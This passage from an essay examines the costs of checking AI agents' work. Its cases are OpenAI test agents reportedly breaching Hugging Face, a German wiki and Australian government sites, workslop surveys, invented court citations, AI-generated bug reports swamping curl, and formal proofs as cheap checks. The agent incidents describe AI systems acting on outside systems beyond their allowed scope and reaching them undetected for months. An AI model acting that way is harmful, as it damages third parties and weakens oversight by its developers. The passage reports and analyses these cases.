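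| Australian government sites, June | OpenAI, in mid-August | OpenAI notified four agencies between 10 and 24 September |

OpenAI could trace the activity to its own tests only after someone had searched the right logs. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that his government's first notice was an email to a general inbox, weeks after OpenAI had found the problem.

Seetharaman and colleagues report that outsiders found many of the incidents before OpenAI did, and that the company did not notice several of them for months. They also say that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged widening an investigation, which OpenAI denies. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters had published it. No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most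 powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki case.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, examined the Hugging Face breach with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to roughly the week of the breach and to a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies they investigate for future access. Gujarat's factory auditors faced much the same pressure when their clients could replace them. This pressure doesn't show that the three researchers held anything back, but readers have no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks for testing their findings.

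### Who was repaid

Australia has received an apology and an offer from OpenAI, which is to provide credits from a $1 billion fund and set up a taskforce that is due to make recommendations by the end of the year. If the credits pay for OpenAI's own models, they cost the company less than their face value. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI sells computing at a 70% margin, so a $100 credit would cost it about $30.

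Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. ITPro does not report that OpenAI agreed. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Nolan mentions any payment to the wiki's moderator or to the researchers who rebuilt its pages.

Without a rule on repayment, one would expect roughly this pattern. A government can embarrass a company in public, and a well-known business can ask to meet its executives. A moderator who lost 47 hours would have to find a lawyer, and the claim would be worth less than the lawyer's fee.

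### Time spent checking AI's written work

A bad report does less damage than a break-in, but many more people have to deal with bad reports. Most of the evidence on how much time this takes comes from surveys, which rely on people's memories.

Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. "Workslop" is their word for AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. About 40% of respondents had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took just under two hours to deal with. Using respondents' salaries, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people with 41% affected.

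That total deserves some scepticism. Respondents judged for themselves what was workslop and whether an AI had made it, and people remember irritating cases best. BetterUp, which ran the survey with researchers at Stanford, sells coaching to employers. The survey also didn't compare workslop with bad work by humans, which wastes time too. The finding about who loses time is more robust than the estimate of how much. The sender saves time while the recipient loses it, and if they work for different companies, the sender's employer has no reason to notice.

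In January 2026, Workday, the maker of the hiring software in Mobley's lawsuit, published *Beyond Productivity*, a survey of 3,200 employees. Workday concluded that workers lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to correcting and redoing its output. Workday sells AI tools to employers, and respondents estimated both the time saved and the time lost.

People can be badly wrong about such estimates. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better than those of early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current work. But the gap between measured and remembered time is still a reason to distrust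 any survey that reports hours.

The same shift of effort appears on a larger scale in scientific research. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

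Suppose a laboratory can run four experiments a month and used to have four good ideas a month. If AI raises the number of good ideas to six, the laboratory will have 24 untested ideas after a year, even though nobody is working more slowly. Whether this leaves the laboratory worse off is debatable. It can now choose the best four ideas of six, which is an improvement, but choosing takes time. Google and Google DeepMind carried out the study with a group at MIT, and both companies gain from a favourable picture of AI in science. The finding about backlogs is somewhat more credible because it is the less flattering part of the results.

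### Invented citations in court

Court decisions are a different kind of evidence, because judges write down what happened. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, usually citations to nonexistent cases. It passed 1,000 decisions in the first half of 2026.

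The database can't show how common the problem is. It includes a case only if someone noticed the false citation, a judge wrote about it and the decision reached Charlotin. The count may have grown partly because judges and opponents are looking harder. Many of the cases involve people without lawyers, who may have no other affordable help.

Who pays depends on the judge. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a retired judge managing disputes over evidence found that about a third of the citations in one brief were wrong. Two law firms had to pay the other side about $31,000 towards its costs, which comes close to fully repaying the people who did the checking.

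In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented, and ordered the lawyer to pay the court a $10,000 fine. The judges awarded nothing to the opposing side, partly because its lawyers had not spotted the inventions either. The ruling gives opponents a reason to check citations, but it left a party that had trusted a signed brief without compensation.

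A fine of that size may be too small to make lawyers check. Suppose that checking a brief's citations takes two hours and costs 600 dollars, and that one unchecked brief in 50 leads to a 10,000-dollar fine. The expected fine for not checking is then only 200 dollars, so a lawyer who thinks only about the fine would skip the check. Any deterrence has to come from embarrassment, the risk to the lawyer's licence and the client's anger.

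### Software maintainers and bug rewards

Many software projects pay outsiders who report security flaws. AI has made it easy to produce a report that looks convincing, but maintainers still have to investigate each one.

The best-known example is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a Thousand Slops* (2025) that each security report occupied three or four members of the security team for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. By Stenberg's lowest time estimate, the team's combined work per real flaw rose from 10–13 hours to at least 30–40. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

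The Node.js project, whose software runs JavaScript on servers, kept accepting reports of flaws but restricted who could submit them. From January 2026, it required reporters to have a minimum reputation score on HackerOne, the platform that handles the reports. People earn that score by submitting reports that turn out to be sound. This moves some of the burden to careless reporters, but it also shuts out newcomers who have found real flaws.

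By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was reporting that curl had largely stopped receiving worthless submissions. Good ones, mostly found with the help of AI, were now arriving in such numbers that they took up hours of each day. That time was better spent, since it went to fixing real flaws, but the maintainers' workload didn't fall because the number of reports rose along with their quality.

These accounts come from maintainers who were fed up enough to write them. Projects that coped quietly, or that nobody maintains any more, are missing. Stenberg's figures have the advantage that curl publishes most of its reports, so others can read what the team read.

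### Sending the cost back to the producer

Filing certifications are meant to make producers check their own work. In 2023, the Texas federal judge Brantley Starr began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar rule but decided against it in 2024. One objection is that lawyers already vouch for a filing's contents by signing it. A lawyer can also sign a certificate in seconds without checking anything. The certificate makes punishment easier afterwards, because the lawyer can't plead ignorance of the duty, but the reader still has to find the error.

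The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) limits each author to five submissions, makes the submissions public under the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

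Each rule puts a different burden on the producer. Under the limit, anyone with more than five papers to submit has to leave out a better paper to include a weak one. Publication puts the author's reputation at risk before review begins. The video takes an honest author an hour or two to make, and takes much longer for someone who first has to learn what the paper proves.

The rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and in November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. There might have been even more without the rules, but one year is not enough to tell. An author can also explain a wrong proof fluently in a video, so reviewers still have to check the mathematics, now for about twice as many papers.

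### Certificates that are cheap to check

For some kinds of work, the producer can supply evidence that makes checking almost effortless. Suppose a producer claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. Checking this by trial and error could take dozens of divisions. But if the producer has already found the factors 83 and 97 and includes them with the claim, anyone can confirm it with one multiplication, without having to trust the producer.

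Machine-checked proofs extend this idea to whole theorems. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks every step. Writing the formal version may take a person many months or an AI a lot of computing, but the check often takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The program rejects any proof with a gap, even if the author was careless or dishonest, and the check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

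The program checks that the proof establishes the statement as written, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this may prove a true theorem about differences that isn't the one they intended. A definition can also be so narrow that nothing satisfies it, and then every statement about such things is trivially true. A human expert therefore has to read the statement, its definitions and any extra assumptions. These are usually far shorter than the proof, so the program still saves most of the checking work.

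A proof about the invoice agent would have the same problem. A developer might prove that its software never pays an account missing from the firm's supplier list. If a clerk had typed the wrong account number into the list, the proof would still be correct and the 9,000 euros would still go to the wrong account. The proof would still help an investigator, who could rule out a payment to an unlisted account and go straight to checking the list.

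Most of what agents do has no such certificate, because nobody can write down exactly what a right result would be. "Find us a reliable supplier" can't be turned into a formal statement to prove, and whether a supplier is reliable depends on facts about the world that no program can derive. Partial certificates are more common. A programming agent can supply tests that its code passes, though the tests may miss the case that matters. A signed mandate lets a shop check a spending limit instantly, and an inclusion proof makes it just as quick to check that an entry is in a log. The producer or deployer does the work once and every later checker has less to do, so it makes sense to require these certificates wherever the question is precise enough to allow them.

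### What the figures leave out

No one knows the total cost of checking AI agents, and adding up the published figures would not give it. OpenAI's half a million dollars a day is the computing cost of one company's search of its own past activity. The workslop estimate is the time people remember spending, multiplied by salaries, and the court awards are partly punishment. Some costs are counted twice, for instance if a lawyer who spends an evening tracing false citations also answers a survey about bad AI work. The figures also leave out some costs, including Hugging Face's bill and the wiki moderator's hours.

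Case reports also come almost entirely from failures that someone discovered and made public. A rise in reported cases could mean that agents are causing more harm, that more people use them, or that more people are looking for failures. In OpenAI's review, for example, the number of known incidents kept rising as staff read more logs of past events.

These sources also do not distinguish wasted time from worthwhile checking. A survey of hours counts two hours spent rewriting a useless report the same as two hours spent catching a false diagnosis. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure what the checks caught as well as how long they took. They would also need to count the checks that deployers skip because others would bear the harm, even though skipped checks do not appear in spending records. The published figures omit routine checks that find nothing wrong, such as a clerk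 comparing an account number with the supplier list, and these may well be the largest part of the cost.
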